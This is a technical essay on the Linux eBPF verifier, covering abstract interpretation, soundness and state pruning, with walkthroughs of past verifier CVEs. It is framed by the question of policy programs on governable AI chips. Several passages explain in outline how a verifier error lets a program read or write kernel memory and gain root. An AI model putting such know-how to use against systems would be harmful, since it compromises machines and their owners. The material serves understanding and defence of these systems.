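# Verifier bugs in eBPF and other kernel bytecode, and what they imply for policy programs on AI chips

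## How Linux checks and runs bytecode inside the kernel

eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) is a small instruction set in which people write programs for the Linux kernel to run. Its programs are bytecode: instructions for a simple imaginary processor, which the kernel translates for the real one. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has complete control of the machine, so eBPF poses a general problem in a concrete form: when can a system safely run code it did not write at its highest privilege? Linux relies mainly on a static checker, the verifier, which analyses each program without executing it and either accepts or rejects it before its first run.

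Designers of governable AI chips face the same question, because some proposals would let an authority send a chip new policy programs after it is sold. Those programs would determine what the chip may do, so they would need more control over it than the owner's own software has.

### Kernel mode and the reasons to put code there

A processor runs code in at least two modes. In user mode, where browsers, databases and most other software run, a program can access only the memory that the kernel has given it. To do things like open a file or send a packet, it makes a system call, and the kernel does the work. Code in kernel mode can read and write any memory and reconfigure the hardware, so a bug there can crash the machine, and an attacker who takes control of that code controls the whole machine.

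Privilege escalation means going from limited rights to greater ones. Manfred Paul won $30,000 at the 2020 Pwn2Own hacking contest by exploiting a bug in the eBPF verifier to go from a standard user account to root, the administrator account (Paul, 2020, *CVE-2020-8835*).

Given that risk, why let outside code into the kernel at all? The original reason was the cost of copying. A network monitor runs in user mode, but packets arrive in the kernel, and a monitor usually wants only a few of them. If the kernel copies every packet out so that the monitor can throw most of them away, it wastes a great deal of work. McCanne and Jacobson (1993), in *The BSD Packet Filter*, described a system that let the monitor hand the kernel a small filter program instead. On their test machine, rejecting a large packet took about 5 microseconds, against 450 for Sun's existing facility, which copied each packet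 before filtering it. (The idea of an interpreter in the kernel was older. They credit it to a packet filter that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford completed in 1980.)

The bytecode, now known as classic BPF, was tiny. A filter that keeps only Internet Protocol packets takes four instructions: one loads the two bytes that give the packet's type, one compares them with the code for IP, one returns a non-zero number to keep the packet, and one returns zero to discard it. Much of the safety came from checks at run time. If a filter tried to read past the end of a packet or divide by zero, the interpreter stopped it and discarded the packet.

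Linux adopted BPF in 1997, according to *BPF In-kernel Virtual Machine*, a tutorial by eBPF's creator, Alexei Starovoitov. The kernel still uses the classic bytecode for seccomp filters, which restrict the system calls a process may make. Starovoitov proposed the extended version, eBPF, in 2013. In September 2014, *The BPF system call API, version 14* (Corbet, 2014) reported that his patches for a new system call, bpf(), by then in their fourteenth version, had been accepted into the kernel's networking tree. Linux 3.18 brought eBPF to users that December. The Linux manual presents eBPF as an extension of classic BPF, but *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi et al., 2024) denies that the old design influenced the new one.

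eBPF is now used for much more than filtering. *BPF and security* (Edge, 2023) reports several examples from a talk by Starovoitov. Facebook used an eBPF program in the network driver to fend off a flood of 500 gigabits per second. Android uses another to count each phone's traffic by destination. Programs at the kernel's security hooks can refuse operations, and the system manager systemd uses one to block certain types of file system from being mounted. People could do most of this by changing the kernel itself, but Gbadamosi and colleagues point out that rolling out a new kernel across a large fleet takes weeks or months, and that one bug in the new code can bring down production servers.

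### One program, from loading to execution

The manual page for the bpf() call, Linux man-pages' *bpf(2)*, includes a short program that counts packets by protocol. eBPF's imaginary processor has eleven 64-bit registers, r0 to r10. When a program starts, r1 holds a pointer to its context, the data that the kernel hands it (here, a packet), and r10 points to the top of a small stack for temporary values. In words, the counter goes like this:

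1. Copy r1 into r6.
2. Load the packet's protocol number, a single byte, into r0.
3. Store r0 on the stack, in the four bytes just below the top.
4. Copy r10 into r2.
5. Subtract 4 from r2, so that it points at the stored number.
6. Put a reference to the map into r1.
7. Call the map-lookup helper, which leaves its result in r0.
8. If r0 is zero, jump to line 11.
9. Put 1 into r1.
10. Add r1 to the eight-byte number that r0 points to.
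11. Put 0 into r0.
12. Exit.

A map is a data store in the kernel that eBPF programs and user programs share. This one is an array of 256 counters, one for each possible protocol number. A helper is a kernel function that an eBPF program may call.

An ordinary user-mode program loads the counter. It first makes a bpf() call to create the map and gets back a file descriptor, a number that refers to the map from then on. A second bpf() call passes the twelve instructions and a program type to the kernel. The type determines the format of the context and which helpers the bytecode may call. The counter is a socket filter, so its context is a packet. A tracing program would get a set of register values and a different list of helpers.

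**Verification.** The verifier looks first at the program's structure. It rejects programs with unreachable instructions or with loops that it cannot show to end. (The manual page still lists loops among the features that authors must do without. That is out of date: Gbadamosi and colleagues describe how the verifier now steps through a loop iteration by iteration, up to a limit on the total number of instructions it will examine.)

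The verifier then simulates the program along every possible execution path, recording what each register could hold. At the start, r1 holds a pointer to the context, r10 points to the stack, and every other register is unreadable until the program writes to it. After line 3, the verifier treats four bytes of the stack as initialised. At line 7, it compares the arguments with the helper's declared requirements: r1 must refer to a map, and r2 must point to enough initialised bytes for one of the map's keys, which are four bytes long here. If the author had created the map with eight-byte keys, the verifier would have rejected the program at this line, because eight bytes from that address would run past the end of the stack.

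A lookup can fail, so afterwards r0 gets a special type, which Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes as either a pointer to a map value or null. The program may not read or write through r0 while it has this type. Line 8 tests whether r0 is zero and, if so, skips the addition. Otherwise, r0 becomes a proper pointer to an eight-byte value, so the eight-byte addition in line 10 fits. A one-byte number always falls within an array of 256 entries, so the lookup in this program never fails, but the verifier would still reject the program without line 8.

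When the verifier accepts a program, it has established, roughly, that the program stays within the memory it may use, leaks no kernel addresses to user programs, releases whatever it acquires, and ends. It does not check whether the program does anything sensible. The running example in Gbadamosi and colleagues' paper discards all incoming traffic of one common type (UDP over IPv4), yet it is safe in the verifier's sense.

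**Rewriting.** After accepting the program, the kernel modifies it, so the code that runs differs slightly from the code submitted. The kernel deletes branches that the verifier found unreachable and replaces some helper calls with faster equivalents. For example, it can replace the lookup in line 7 with pointer arithmetic.

**Compilation.** The JIT (just-in-time) compiler translates the verified bytecode into machine code, usually one machine instruction for each bytecode instruction, and marks that code read-only. A kernel without a JIT compiler can interpret the bytecode instead, which is slower.

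**Attachment and execution.** The second bpf() call returns a file descriptor for the program but does not run it. The user program makes another system call to attach the counter to a network socket. The kernel then runs the compiled code in kernel mode for each packet that reaches the socket. Once a second, the user program reads the map and prints the totals. Other kinds of eBPF program attach to network drivers, security checks or the entry points of kernel functions.

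### Soundness and precision

The verifier can err by accepting an unsafe program or by rejecting a safe one. It is sound if every program it accepts is safe, and it is more precise the fewer safe programs it rejects. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes soundness as the ability to reject unsafe code and precision as the ability to accept safe code. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker can be sound by rejecting every program or avoid rejecting safe programs by accepting every program.

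Getting both is hard because the verifier cannot try every combination of inputs. It has to work with summaries of the values each register might hold (ranges and known bits), and summaries lose information. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give a neat example. A program packs two stack traces, which are records of the function calls in progress, one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first call to a helper writes some number of bytes, *u*, and once the program has dealt with errors, *u* lies between 0 and 800. The second call starts writing at position *u* and may write at most 800 − *u* bytes. The furthest it can reach is therefore

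*u* + (800 − *u*) = 800,

which is the end of the buffer, whatever *u* is. The program is safe.

The verifier rejects the program because it tracks the range of each register separately. It records a starting position in [0, 800] and a length in [0, 800]. Adding the two ranges gives [0, 1600], and 1600 is past the end of the buffer. The separate ranges don't record that the length can be large only when the starting position is small. Known methods can track such relations, but Cai and colleagues consider them impractical inside the kernel because they run slowly and would add a lot of code.

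*bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a set of proposed kernel patches, describes similar cases from real software. In one, the program checks that a copy of a number is at most 499, then uses the lowest nine bits of the original as a position in a 501-byte value. This is safe, but the verifier does not connect the copy with the original, so it allows for a position as high as 511 and rejects the program.

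Rejections like these make extra work for developers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 code changes that developers made to popular eBPF projects to get past the verifier, and finds that the original program was safe in all 72. The most common remedy, used in 27 cases, was to split up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a cache that runs in the kernel, had to split it into seven programs. A false rejection can also disrupt a live system. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an incident in which the verifier rejected valid networking programs when a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost connectivity.

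Kernel developers are therefore under steady pressure to make the verifier more precise, which usually takes more reasoning and so more code that has to be correct. The bug that Paul exploited was in a function they had added because the verifier was rejecting safe programs. The function drew an invalid conclusion about a register's contents, which made the verifier unsound.

### Why Linux checks in advance

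Linux could instead have confined programs at run time, as web browsers do with JavaScript and WebAssembly. Starovoitov argues against this in Edge's report, saying that such a sandbox must handle any code, so it has to keep checking while the code runs, which slows the code down. The kernel checks an eBPF program once, and the program then runs with "practically no run-time checks". This argument is strong for code that handles every packet in a network driver, where Gbadamosi and colleagues put the time available on the scale of nanoseconds.

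Speed is perhaps not the only reason to check programs before they run. When a run-time check fails, the kernel has to handle the failure. Classic BPF could stop the filter and discard the packet, because the filter held nothing that the rest of the kernel needed back. An eBPF program may hold a lock or a reference to a kernel object, so the kernel would have to clean up after stopping it partway. The verifier avoids much of this trouble by requiring in advance that every path through the program release what it acquired.

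For certain loads through pointers that the verifier does not fully trust, the JIT compiler also adds fault handling, so that if the load fails, the program receives zeros and the kernel keeps running. Most memory accesses have no such protection at run time. As Paul notes, the compiled program runs in kernel space with no further sandbox around it, so one wrong conclusion by the verifier can be enough to give an attacker control of the machine.

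### What has to be correct

The trusted computing base of a security guarantee is all the code and hardware that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. One strength of eBPF's design is that this base excludes the program's author, source language, and compiler. The verifier checks the bytecode itself, so it should still catch an unsafe program if any of these is faulty or malicious.

What remains inside is large, though:

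- The verifier itself. When its maintainer split up the source file, the part left over still came to 20,000 lines, by the count of Starovoitov, in *Merge branch 'bpf-split-verifier-c'*.
- The rewriting stage, which runs after the verifier has accepted the program. Starovoitov moved it into a file of its own, of about 2,450 lines.
- The JIT compiler. Each family of processors needs its own, and the manual page lists ten.
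- The helpers and the code behind the maps. The verifier checks that a program calls a helper with valid arguments, but it does not examine what the helper then does.
- The descriptions of helpers and contexts that the verifier consults. If one of them misstates what a helper requires or returns, the verifier will reason correctly from a false premise.
- The rest of the kernel, since it shares the same memory and privileges, and the compiler that built it.
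- The processor, which must carry out the machine code without side effects that the verifier's simulation leaves out.

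## How the verifier tracks values, and how that tracking has failed

The packet counter read and wrote at fixed positions, so the verifier had almost no arithmetic to track. Many programs compute a position as they run. If a program adds a number to a pointer to the start of a 4,000-byte map value, the verifier must prove before the program runs that the number can never be 4,000 or more. It does this with abstract values, which summarise all the values a register might hold at a given line. In each of the four bugs described below, the summary left out the value the register actually held. Each bug has a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

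### Five abstract values for one register

A program can read a register's 64 bits in more than one way. Sixty-four ones mean 2⁶⁴ − 1 if the program treats the register as unsigned and −1 if it treats it as signed. eBPF also has 32-bit versions of its arithmetic and jump instructions, which work only on the lower half of the register. So for each register that holds a number, the verifier keeps five abstract values. Vishwanathan and colleagues define them as follows for Linux 7.1-rc1, a test release of 2026:

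| Abstract value | The numbers *x* it stands for |
|---|---|
| Unsigned 64-bit interval [*a*, *b*] | *x*, read as unsigned, lies between *a* and *b* |
| Signed 64-bit interval [*a*, *b*] | *x*, read as signed, lies between *a* and *b* |
| Unsigned 32-bit interval [*a*, *b*] | the lower half of *x*, read as unsigned, lies between *a* and *b* |
| Signed 32-bit interval [*a*, *b*] | the lower half of *x*, read as signed, lies between *a* and *b* |
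| Tnum (*v*, *m*) | *x* AND NOT *m* = *v* |

A tnum, or tristate number, records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. The mask *m* has a 1 at every unknown bit, and the value *v* holds the known bits, with a 0 at every unknown one. A number *x* matches the tnum if the bitwise operation *x* AND NOT *m*, which sets the unknown bits of *x* to 0, gives *v*. For example, the four-bit tnum 01?0, where the question mark is an unknown bit, has *v* = 0100 and *m* = 0010. It stands for 4 (0100) and 6 (0110).

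The five overlap a lot, but each can express things that the others can't. Paul gives the example of a register that holds either −1 or 0. Its signed interval is [−1, 0], but its unsigned interval must run from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, because −1 has the same bits as the largest unsigned number. A tnum can record that a number is even, or a multiple of 8, which no interval can. The lower half of a register can also hold a small number when the full register holds a very large one. One of the kernel's tests, *bpf: Test_verifier, add alu32 bounds tracking tests*, starts from a register whose upper half is all ones and whose lower half is 1.

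A number counts as possible only if it fits all five.

### When an operator is sound

Write γ(*a*) for the set of numbers that an abstract value *a* stands for, so that γ([4, 6]) is {4, 5, 6} and γ(01?0) is {4, 6}. When the program carries out an operation *f*, such as adding 10, the verifier applies an abstract operator *g* to its summary. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2021), in *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers*, state the condition that *g* has to meet for every *a*:

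*f*(γ(*a*)) ⊆ γ(*g*(*a*))

The left side is the set of results the machine could produce by applying *f* to each number that *a* stands for. The right side is the set of numbers the new summary allows. Every number on the left must also be on the right. Extra numbers on the right only make the verifier less precise, but a missing one is a soundness bug.

Suppose a register holds 4 or 6, so the verifier has the interval [4, 6] and the tnum 01?0. If the program adds 10, the register then holds 14 or 16. The verifier adds 10 to both ends of the interval and gets [14, 16], which covers both possible values but also includes 15, which can't occur. The tnum is less precise. In binary, 14 is 01110 and 16 is 10000. These agree only in the last bit, so the new tnum is ????0, which stands for every even number from 0 to 30. The carry has turned one unknown bit into four. Together, the interval and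 the tnum are still exact here, because 14 and 16 are the only even numbers in [14, 16].

(Real registers can also overflow: adding 1 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 gives 0. When that might happen, the verifier can't simply add the ends of the intervals.)

The verifier can narrow a register's range of possible values at a branch, even though the branch doesn't change the register. If a register lies in [5, 15] and the program jumps when it is greater than 10, the verifier narrows the interval to [11, 15] on the path that jumps and to [5, 10] on the other. This is sound only if every value the register can actually have on a path remains in the verifier's summary for that path.

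After each of these steps, the verifier uses the abstract values to tighten one another. The smallest number that a tnum allows is *v*, and the largest is *v* with all the unknown bits set to 1, so the verifier can cut off any part of the unsigned interval outside that range. Conversely, if both ends of the interval begin with the same bits, every number between them does too, so the verifier can mark those bits as known in the tnum. If the unsigned maximum is below 2⁶³, the number can't be negative, so the verifier can raise a negative signed minimum to 0.

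These exchanges don't always find the tightest range. Vishwanathan and colleagues give the example of the interval [10, 14] with the tnum 1?0?, which stands for 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 satisfy both, but the verifier stops at [10, 13], which is less precise but still safe. More worryingly, the exchanges can spread an error in one of the five to the others.

The verifier can also produce an empty interval. Suppose a register's tnum shows that it is exactly 15, its interval is still the looser [0, 15], and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older verifier, which consulted only the interval at this point, would follow the impossible branch, narrow the interval to [0, 10], and then raise the minimum to 15 to match the tnum. The resulting interval, [15, 10], contains no numbers. Vishwanathan and colleagues prove that if the operators are sound, a contradiction like this at a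 branch means that no run of the program can take that branch. The kernel has usually responded by resetting the bounds to allow any value and continuing verification.

### CVE-2017-16995: a constant with the wrong sign

Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, announced this bug in December 2017. It involved putting a constant into a register, one of the simplest things a program can do.

eBPF has two instructions for loading a 32-bit constant. The 64-bit version copies the constant's top bit throughout the upper half of the register, so that −1 stays −1. The 32-bit version fills the upper half with zeros. As Horn (2017), in *Linux >=4.9: eBPF memory corruption bugs*, explained, the verifier treated both as if they were the 64-bit version.

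When a program used the 32-bit instruction to load a constant of thirty-two ones, the machine's register held 2³² − 1, about 4.3 billion, but the verifier recorded −1. If the program then added 1, the register held 2³² and the verifier recorded 0. The verifier's error was in a single recorded value, with no ranges or unknown bits involved.

The bug first appeared in Linux 4.9. According to Horn's patch, *bpf: fix incorrect sign extension in check_alu_op()* (2017), users without administrative rights could exploit it from 4.14 onwards unless an administrator had disabled unprivileged BPF, which lets such users load eBPF programs.

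At least two other bugs in Horn's announcement were closely related to this one. The first occurred when the verifier truncated a 64-bit range to its lower 32 bits. If a number lies between 2³² − 8 and 2³² + 7, its lower half is either one of the eight largest 32-bit numbers or a number from 0 to 7. The verifier kept the large numbers and left out the small ones. The second bug was in 32-bit arithmetic. When a program multiplied 2³⁰ by 5 with a 32-bit instruction, the verifier recorded 5,368,709,120, which does not fit into 32 bits. The machine dropped the overflow and got 1,073,741,824.

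Some of the bugs in the batch were simpler mistakes. One function printed an error for a stack pointer with an unknown offset but didn't reject the program. In other places, the verifier's own arithmetic could overflow.

### CVE-2020-8835: a conclusion drawn from two end points

Paul used this bug at Pwn2Own. In early 2020 the verifier had the two 64-bit intervals and the tnum, but not yet the 32-bit intervals. When a program compared the lower half of a register with a constant, the verifier had no good place to store the resulting information about the register's value. The function that the developers added to reduce false rejections tried to store it in the tnum. It took the lower halves of the register's unsigned minimum and maximum, worked out which bits were the same in every number between those two, and marked those bits as known.

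When the minimum was 1 and the maximum was 2³² + 1, the lower half of each was 1, so the function recorded the lower half of the register as exactly 1. But the range from 1 to 2³² + 1 includes every possible lower half. If the true value was 2, for example, its last two bits were 10, but the verifier had recorded them as 01.

Daniel Borkmann, one of eBPF's maintainers, removed the function from the stable kernels. Borkmann (2020), in *bpf: Undo incorrect __reg_bound_offset32 handling*, explained that its inference is valid only when the upper halves of the two bounds match. He had first written a version that checked for this, but it was useless because, when the upper halves match, an earlier step has already extracted the same information. Horn (2020), in *bpf: Fix tnum constraints for 32-bit comparisons*, attributed the error to the function's use of the register's existing range instead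 of the constant in the comparison. If a program tests whether the lower half is greater than 3, for example, any new information comes from the 3. Horn wrote a replacement that used the constant.

Anatoly Trosinenko also ran into this function while fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many generated programs to see what breaks. One of those programs hung. The verifier had marked some of its instructions as unreachable, so the kernel had replaced each of them with a jump to itself. The program then reached one of these jumps and looped there.

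The faulty change also affected far more people than it should have. It was introduced in Linux 5.5, but *CVE-2020-8835: Linux kernel bpf incorrect verifier vulnerability* (Beattie, 2020) lists the stable 5.4 series as affected too. Borkmann attributes this to a machine-learning system that selects fixes for stable kernels and had apparently mistaken the change for a fix.

### CVE-2021-3490: two functions that relied on each other

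Borkmann had written that a proper fix would need a significantly more complex approach, which was already in progress. Linux 5.7 added explicit bounds for the lower half of each register, and Tenable's *CVE-2021-3490* traces the next bug to that change.

Each arithmetic operation now had two tracking functions, one for the 64-bit bounds and one for the 32-bit bounds. *Detection and Mitigation of eBPF Security Risks in the Linux Kernel* (Rosucci, 2025) goes through the code for AND, OR and XOR. If the lower halves of both operands were constants, the 32-bit function returned without updating anything, and a comment in the code gave the reason: the 64-bit function would update the 32-bit bounds. But the 64-bit function did so only if both operands were constants in all 64 bits. When both lower halves were known but one register's upper half was unknown, neither function set the 32-bit bounds.

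Borkmann (2021), in *bpf: Fix alu32 const subreg bound tracking on bitwise operations*, works through a case:

1. The lower half of r2 is known to be 1, so its 32-bit interval is [1, 1]. Its upper half is unknown.
2. r3 is the constant 2³² + 2, whose lower half is 2.
3. The program computes r2 AND r3. In binary, 01 and 10 have no ones in common, so the lower half of the result is 0. The tnum records this correctly.
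4. The 32-bit interval should now be [0, 0]. It is still [1, 1].
5. The verifier refines the interval with the tnum. For the minimum, it keeps the larger of 1 and 0. For the maximum, it keeps the smaller. The interval becomes [1, 0].

This looks just like the empty intervals that arise on impossible branches, but the program does reach this point, and the lower half of r2 is 0. The code for pointer arithmetic treated all inverted bounds as coming from impossible branches, and if a program added such a register to a pointer, the code reclassified the pointer as an unknown number. The verifier stops programs from passing pointers to user space but lets them pass numbers, so an attacker could learn kernel addresses. Rosucci shows that the inverted interval could also lead to a register that the verifier tracked as one constant while it held another at runtime.

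The short fix makes the 32-bit function set the bounds itself when it takes the shortcut. The XOR variant of the bug arrived separately, in Linux 5.10, with a change called "Fix a verifier failure with xor". If that failure was a false rejection, as the title suggests, then an attempt to make the verifier more precise had introduced another soundness bug. The 5.7 change also introduced an error in a register's signed bounds after a 32-bit copy, which Borkmann fixed in December 2021 in *bpf: Fix signed bounds propagation after mov32*.

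### CVE-2026-72111: bounds left over from an earlier value

The most recent of the four involves no arithmetic. Some eBPF programs attached to the kernel's security hooks can read a hook's return value. Each hook may return only values in a known range, so when a program loads a return value into a register, the verifier can narrow the register to that range.

A load replaces whatever was in the register, so the verifier should discard the old bounds first. OSV's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) reports that in this case it instead took the overlap between the hook's range and the old bounds. Suppose, for illustration, that the register had held the constant 0 and that the hook may return anything from −100 to 0. The overlap of [0, 0] and [−100, 0] is [0, 0], so the verifier would record that the register held exactly 0, when it might hold −13. Taking the overlap is correct when both ranges describe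 the same value, but here the old bounds described the value that the load had replaced.

The next branch of the same function, which handles other loads, already did the reset, and the fix added it here too. OSV published the entry in August 2026 and lists Linux 7.1.5, 6.18.40 and 6.12.103 as the first fixed versions in their series.

OSV rates the bug's severity at 8.8 out of 10, assuming the attacker needs only low privileges. That seems high to me for most machines, since Rosucci notes that unprivileged users can load only socket filters, and those do not attach to security hooks. The bug's date is more striking, because Vishwanathan and colleagues report that researchers had proved the verifier's arithmetic and jump operators sound up to Linux 7.1-rc1. The bug was in the handling of memory loads, which those proofs did not cover.

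### From a wrong bound to kernel memory

In Paul's bug, the verifier recorded the last two bits as 01 when they were 10 at runtime. With a little arithmetic on those bits, a program can produce a register that the verifier records as 0 but that holds 1.

Suppose the program multiplies that register by 5,000. The verifier computes 0 × 5,000 and records 0, but when the program runs, the register holds 1 and the result is 5,000. If the program then adds this result to a pointer to the start of a 4,000-byte map value, the pointer points 1,000 bytes past the end of the value, in memory that belongs to something else in the kernel. The verifier will accept a read or a write through that pointer because it has recorded the pointer as still at the start of the map value, where the access would be in bounds.

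The multiplication and addition here both meet the soundness condition, but that condition applies only to numbers in γ(*a*), and the number in the register was no longer one of them. After the first mistake, the verifier can reach a false conclusion even if every later operator works perfectly. The defender therefore has to get every operator right, because an attacker needs only one that is wrong.

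The attacker also controls the multiplier, so they can choose how far out of bounds the access lands. Paul started by reading and writing memory near the map, extended this to anywhere in kernel memory, and used that access to gain root.

A wrong value can also do damage without pointer arithmetic. If it makes a conditional jump appear to go only one way, the verifier checks only that path, and the machine may take the unchecked one. In Trosinenko's case the kernel had already overwritten the instructions on the unchecked path, so the result was a hang rather than something worse.

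### A limit on pointer arithmetic at run time

By the time Paul attacked the verifier, Linux also checked some of the verifier's conclusions against the real values while the program ran. This defence is called ALU sanitation, after the arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that does arithmetic. Borkmann's patch *bpf: prevent out of bounds speculation on pointer arithmetic* introduced it in January 2019 because processors guess which way a branch will go and start executing ahead of time, and a wrong guess could briefly carry a program out of bounds. Checking the real offset also helps against the many verifier bugs, which Paul describes as the reason for ALU sanitation.

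Whenever an unprivileged program adds a register to a pointer or subtracts one from it, the verifier works out a limit for the offset. The kernel then inserts a few instructions before the operation. They subtract the real offset from the limit and use the sign of the result to build a mask of all ones or all zeros, which they combine with the offset. An offset within the limit stays the same, while one that is too large or has the wrong sign becomes 0, so the pointer doesn't move. The sequence avoids conditional jumps because the processor could guess those wrongly too.

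In the original design, the limit was the furthest that the pointer could move and still be in bounds. Paul shows why that was not enough. Take a pointer to the start of 4,000 bytes and a register that the verifier has down as 1,000 but that really holds 2,500. The program adds the register to the pointer twice:

| | Limit on the offset | Position on the verifier's record | Real position |
|---|---|---|---|
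| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| After the first addition | 3,999 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| After the second addition | 2,999 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The real offset, 2,500, is under the limit both times, yet the pointer ends up 1,000 bytes past the end. The check is a second line of defence, meant to catch the verifier's errors, but the verifier calculated how much room was left for the second addition from where it thought the pointer was. The second check therefore depended on the verifier having been right about the first addition.

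Borkmann later narrowed the limit, in *bpf: Tighten speculative pointer arithmetic mask*, to the largest value that the verifier had recorded as possible for the offset register. In the example that would be 1,000, so the first addition would already turn 2,500 into 0. He was again guarding against speculative execution, because two researchers had found that a program could still leak kernel memory through a wrong guess. The verifier sometimes skips a path because it has already checked a more general one, and the limit from the checked path could still be too loose for the skipped one. *bpf: Fix pointer arithmetic mask tightening under state pruning* addressed this gap.

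The day after Borkmann posted the 2019 patch that introduced the defence, Horn replied that it gave programs a new way to read and write kernel memory. The same addition instruction can add an offset to a pointer on one path through a program and add two ordinary numbers on another. The kernel inserted code to limit the pointer offset, but that code ran on both paths and could set an ordinary number to 0 on the second. The verifier still recorded the ordinary sum, so its record could differ from the machine's actual value, and attackers look for such differences.

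To measure the effect of applying these limits to all programs, Borkmann tested them on several large networking programs, including ones from Cilium and from Facebook's load balancer, Katran. The verifier still accepted all of them. Most did not grow, and one went from 20,616 bytes to 20,664. He attributed this to compilers mostly using fixed offsets. He reported code size but not speed, so his results only partly answer Starovoitov's argument against run-time checks. The limits were added only to programs from unprivileged users, so a program loaded by an administrator relies on the verifier alone.

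### The lower half of the register

Three of the four bugs arose where the verifier converted between values for a full register and values for its lower half. In 2017 it incorrectly extended a 32-bit constant to 64 bits. In 2020 it inferred bounds on the lower half from bounds on the full register. In 2021 one function checked whether the lower 32 bits were known, while the other checked all 64. The truncation and multiplication bugs in Horn's batch are of the same kind, as is the one Borkmann fixed in December 2021.

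This keeps happening because a rule that confuses the 32-bit and 64-bit views of a value still gives the right answer for small positive numbers, which most programs use most of the time. The two views differ only when the upper 32 bits are not all zero. Ordinary programs rarely put anything unusual in those bits, but an attacker will do so on purpose.

The bugs of 2020, 2021 and 2026 also each involved a condition that the code relied on but did not check. In 2020, the upper halves of the bounds had to match. In 2021, the other function had to do the update. This assumption was written in a comment above the shortcut, but it was false. In 2026, the old bounds had to be gone.

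The kernel has begun to reduce the number of overlapping summaries, which should leave fewer assumptions of this sort to get wrong. In April 2026, Zingerman's patch *bpf: replace min/max fields with struct cnum{32,64}* merged the signed and unsigned intervals into circular ranges. A comment in the code compares the 32-bit numbers to a clock face, running clockwise from zero at 12 o'clock, with the largest signed number at 5 o'clock and the most negative one at 6. Each range is an arc of the clock, and the same arc represents both the signed and unsigned values. The register that holds −1 or 0 used to need the whole unsigned range, but now needs only a short arc across 12 o'clock.

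The first version was also unsound, because it still compared minimums and maximums to decide whether one range lay inside another. An arc that wraps round far enough has the smallest possible minimum and the largest possible maximum, so any range seemed to fit inside it, even one that lay entirely in the gap between the arc's ends. Zingerman posted a correction the next day and checked the new comparison with a model checker, which searches exhaustively for counterexamples.

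The verifier still keeps two circular ranges for each register, one for the whole register and one for its lower half, and has to carry information between them.

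## How skipped paths and confused pointer types have let unsafe programs through

The bugs described so far arose while the verifier tracked a register along a single path. Most programs have too many paths for the verifier to follow them all, so it skips a path when an earlier check seems to cover it.

### State pruning

Every conditional jump can go two ways, so a program with *n* independent branches in a row has up to 2ⁿ paths. Twenty such branches can give 1,048,576 paths, but the verifier stops after examining a million instructions. The problem was obvious from the start. In *State Pruning*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, Tardy and Chaignon (2025) date the verifier's core to 26 September 2014 and the first version of state pruning to three days later.

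At certain lines, such as those where two branches meet again, the verifier stores its state, meaning the type and abstract values of each register and stack slot. When another path reaches the same line, the verifier compares the new state with the stored one. Suppose the stored state allows every combination of values that the new one allows, and the verifier found nothing wrong between that line and the program's exit. Then it can safely skip the rest of the new path. In the notation used earlier for operators, the condition is

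γ(new state) ⊆ γ(stored state)

When this works everywhere branches rejoin, the verifier examines each side of each branch once. For twenty branches, it checks forty short stretches of code instead of about a million paths.

The condition would rarely hold if applied literally, because two paths that meet usually leave different numbers in some register. The difference often doesn't matter. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, a program reaches a line with either 0 or 1 in r0, and the next instruction overwrites r0. Since 2017 the verifier has tracked which registers a program will still read, and it ignores the others when it compares states.

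Precision marks, which arrived in Linux 5.3 in 2019, let the verifier also ignore numbers that have no bearing on safety, such as a count that the program only adds to and stores. The verifier starts by treating every number as unimportant. As Borkmann (2023) explains in *bpf: Fix incorrect verifier pruning due to missing register precision taints*, it marks a register as needing precision if the program adds the register to a pointer or passes it to a helper as a length. It then walks backwards through the instructions it has just simulated and marks everything that the number depended on. If one of those instructions copied r7 into r6, for example, a mark on r6 after the copy becomes a mark on r7 before it.

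The comparison then follows rules like these:

| The register in the stored state | What it may hold on the new path |
|---|---|
| Not read again by the program | Anything |
| A number without a precision mark | Any number |
| A number with a precision mark | A number whose possible values all lie within the stored ones |
| A pointer into a packet | A pointer into a packet with at least as many bytes already checked |

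The second row saves the most work but also carries the most risk, because if the backward walk misses a register that mattered, the verifier will accept any number there. Chaignon's *state pruning timeline* (2026) lists two fixes to the marks in the same release that introduced them, one for programs with several functions and one for paths that the verifier had pruned.

### A missing mark

Here is a small program that reads from a map value 48 bytes long. All its comparisons are unsigned.

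1. Load two numbers from a packet into r6 and r7.
2. Put 1,000 into r9.
3. If r7 is zero, jump to line 5.
4. Put 0 into r9.
5. If r6 is at most r9, jump to line 7.
6. Put 0 into r6.
7. Add r6 to a pointer to the start of the map value.
8. Read the byte at that address.

The program is unsafe. If the packet supplies 900 for r6 and 0 for r7, then r9 is 1,000, the jump in line 5 skips the reset, and the program reads 900 bytes from the start of a 48-byte value.

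The verifier first explores the path without the jump, so at line 3 it continues to line 4, where r9 becomes 0. Suppose it stores its state at line 5. Both branches from there are safe, because line 6 sets r6 to 0 if it is greater than 0, and otherwise r6 is already 0, so the pointer doesn't move.

Line 7 uses r6 in pointer arithmetic, so the verifier marks r6 and walks backwards. On the path that jumped from line 5 to line 7, it knew that r6 was 0 only because line 5 had compared r6 with r9, and r9 was 0. It should therefore mark r9 too. Suppose it doesn't. When it returns to line 3 and takes the jump, it arrives at line 5 for the second time and compares:

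| | Stored state | New state |
|---|---|---|
| r6 | Any number, marked | Any number |
| r9 | 0, not marked | 1,000 |

r7 also differs, but the program doesn't read it again. The stored state of r6 covers the new one, and r9 has no mark, so the verifier treats any number there as a match. It then skips the rest of the path and accepts the program.

### CVE-2023-2163

Borkmann's patch fixed this bug. When the backward walk reached a comparison between two registers, it did not update the precision marks. The patch adds 15 lines, most of them comments. If either register in a comparison needs precision, the walk now marks both.

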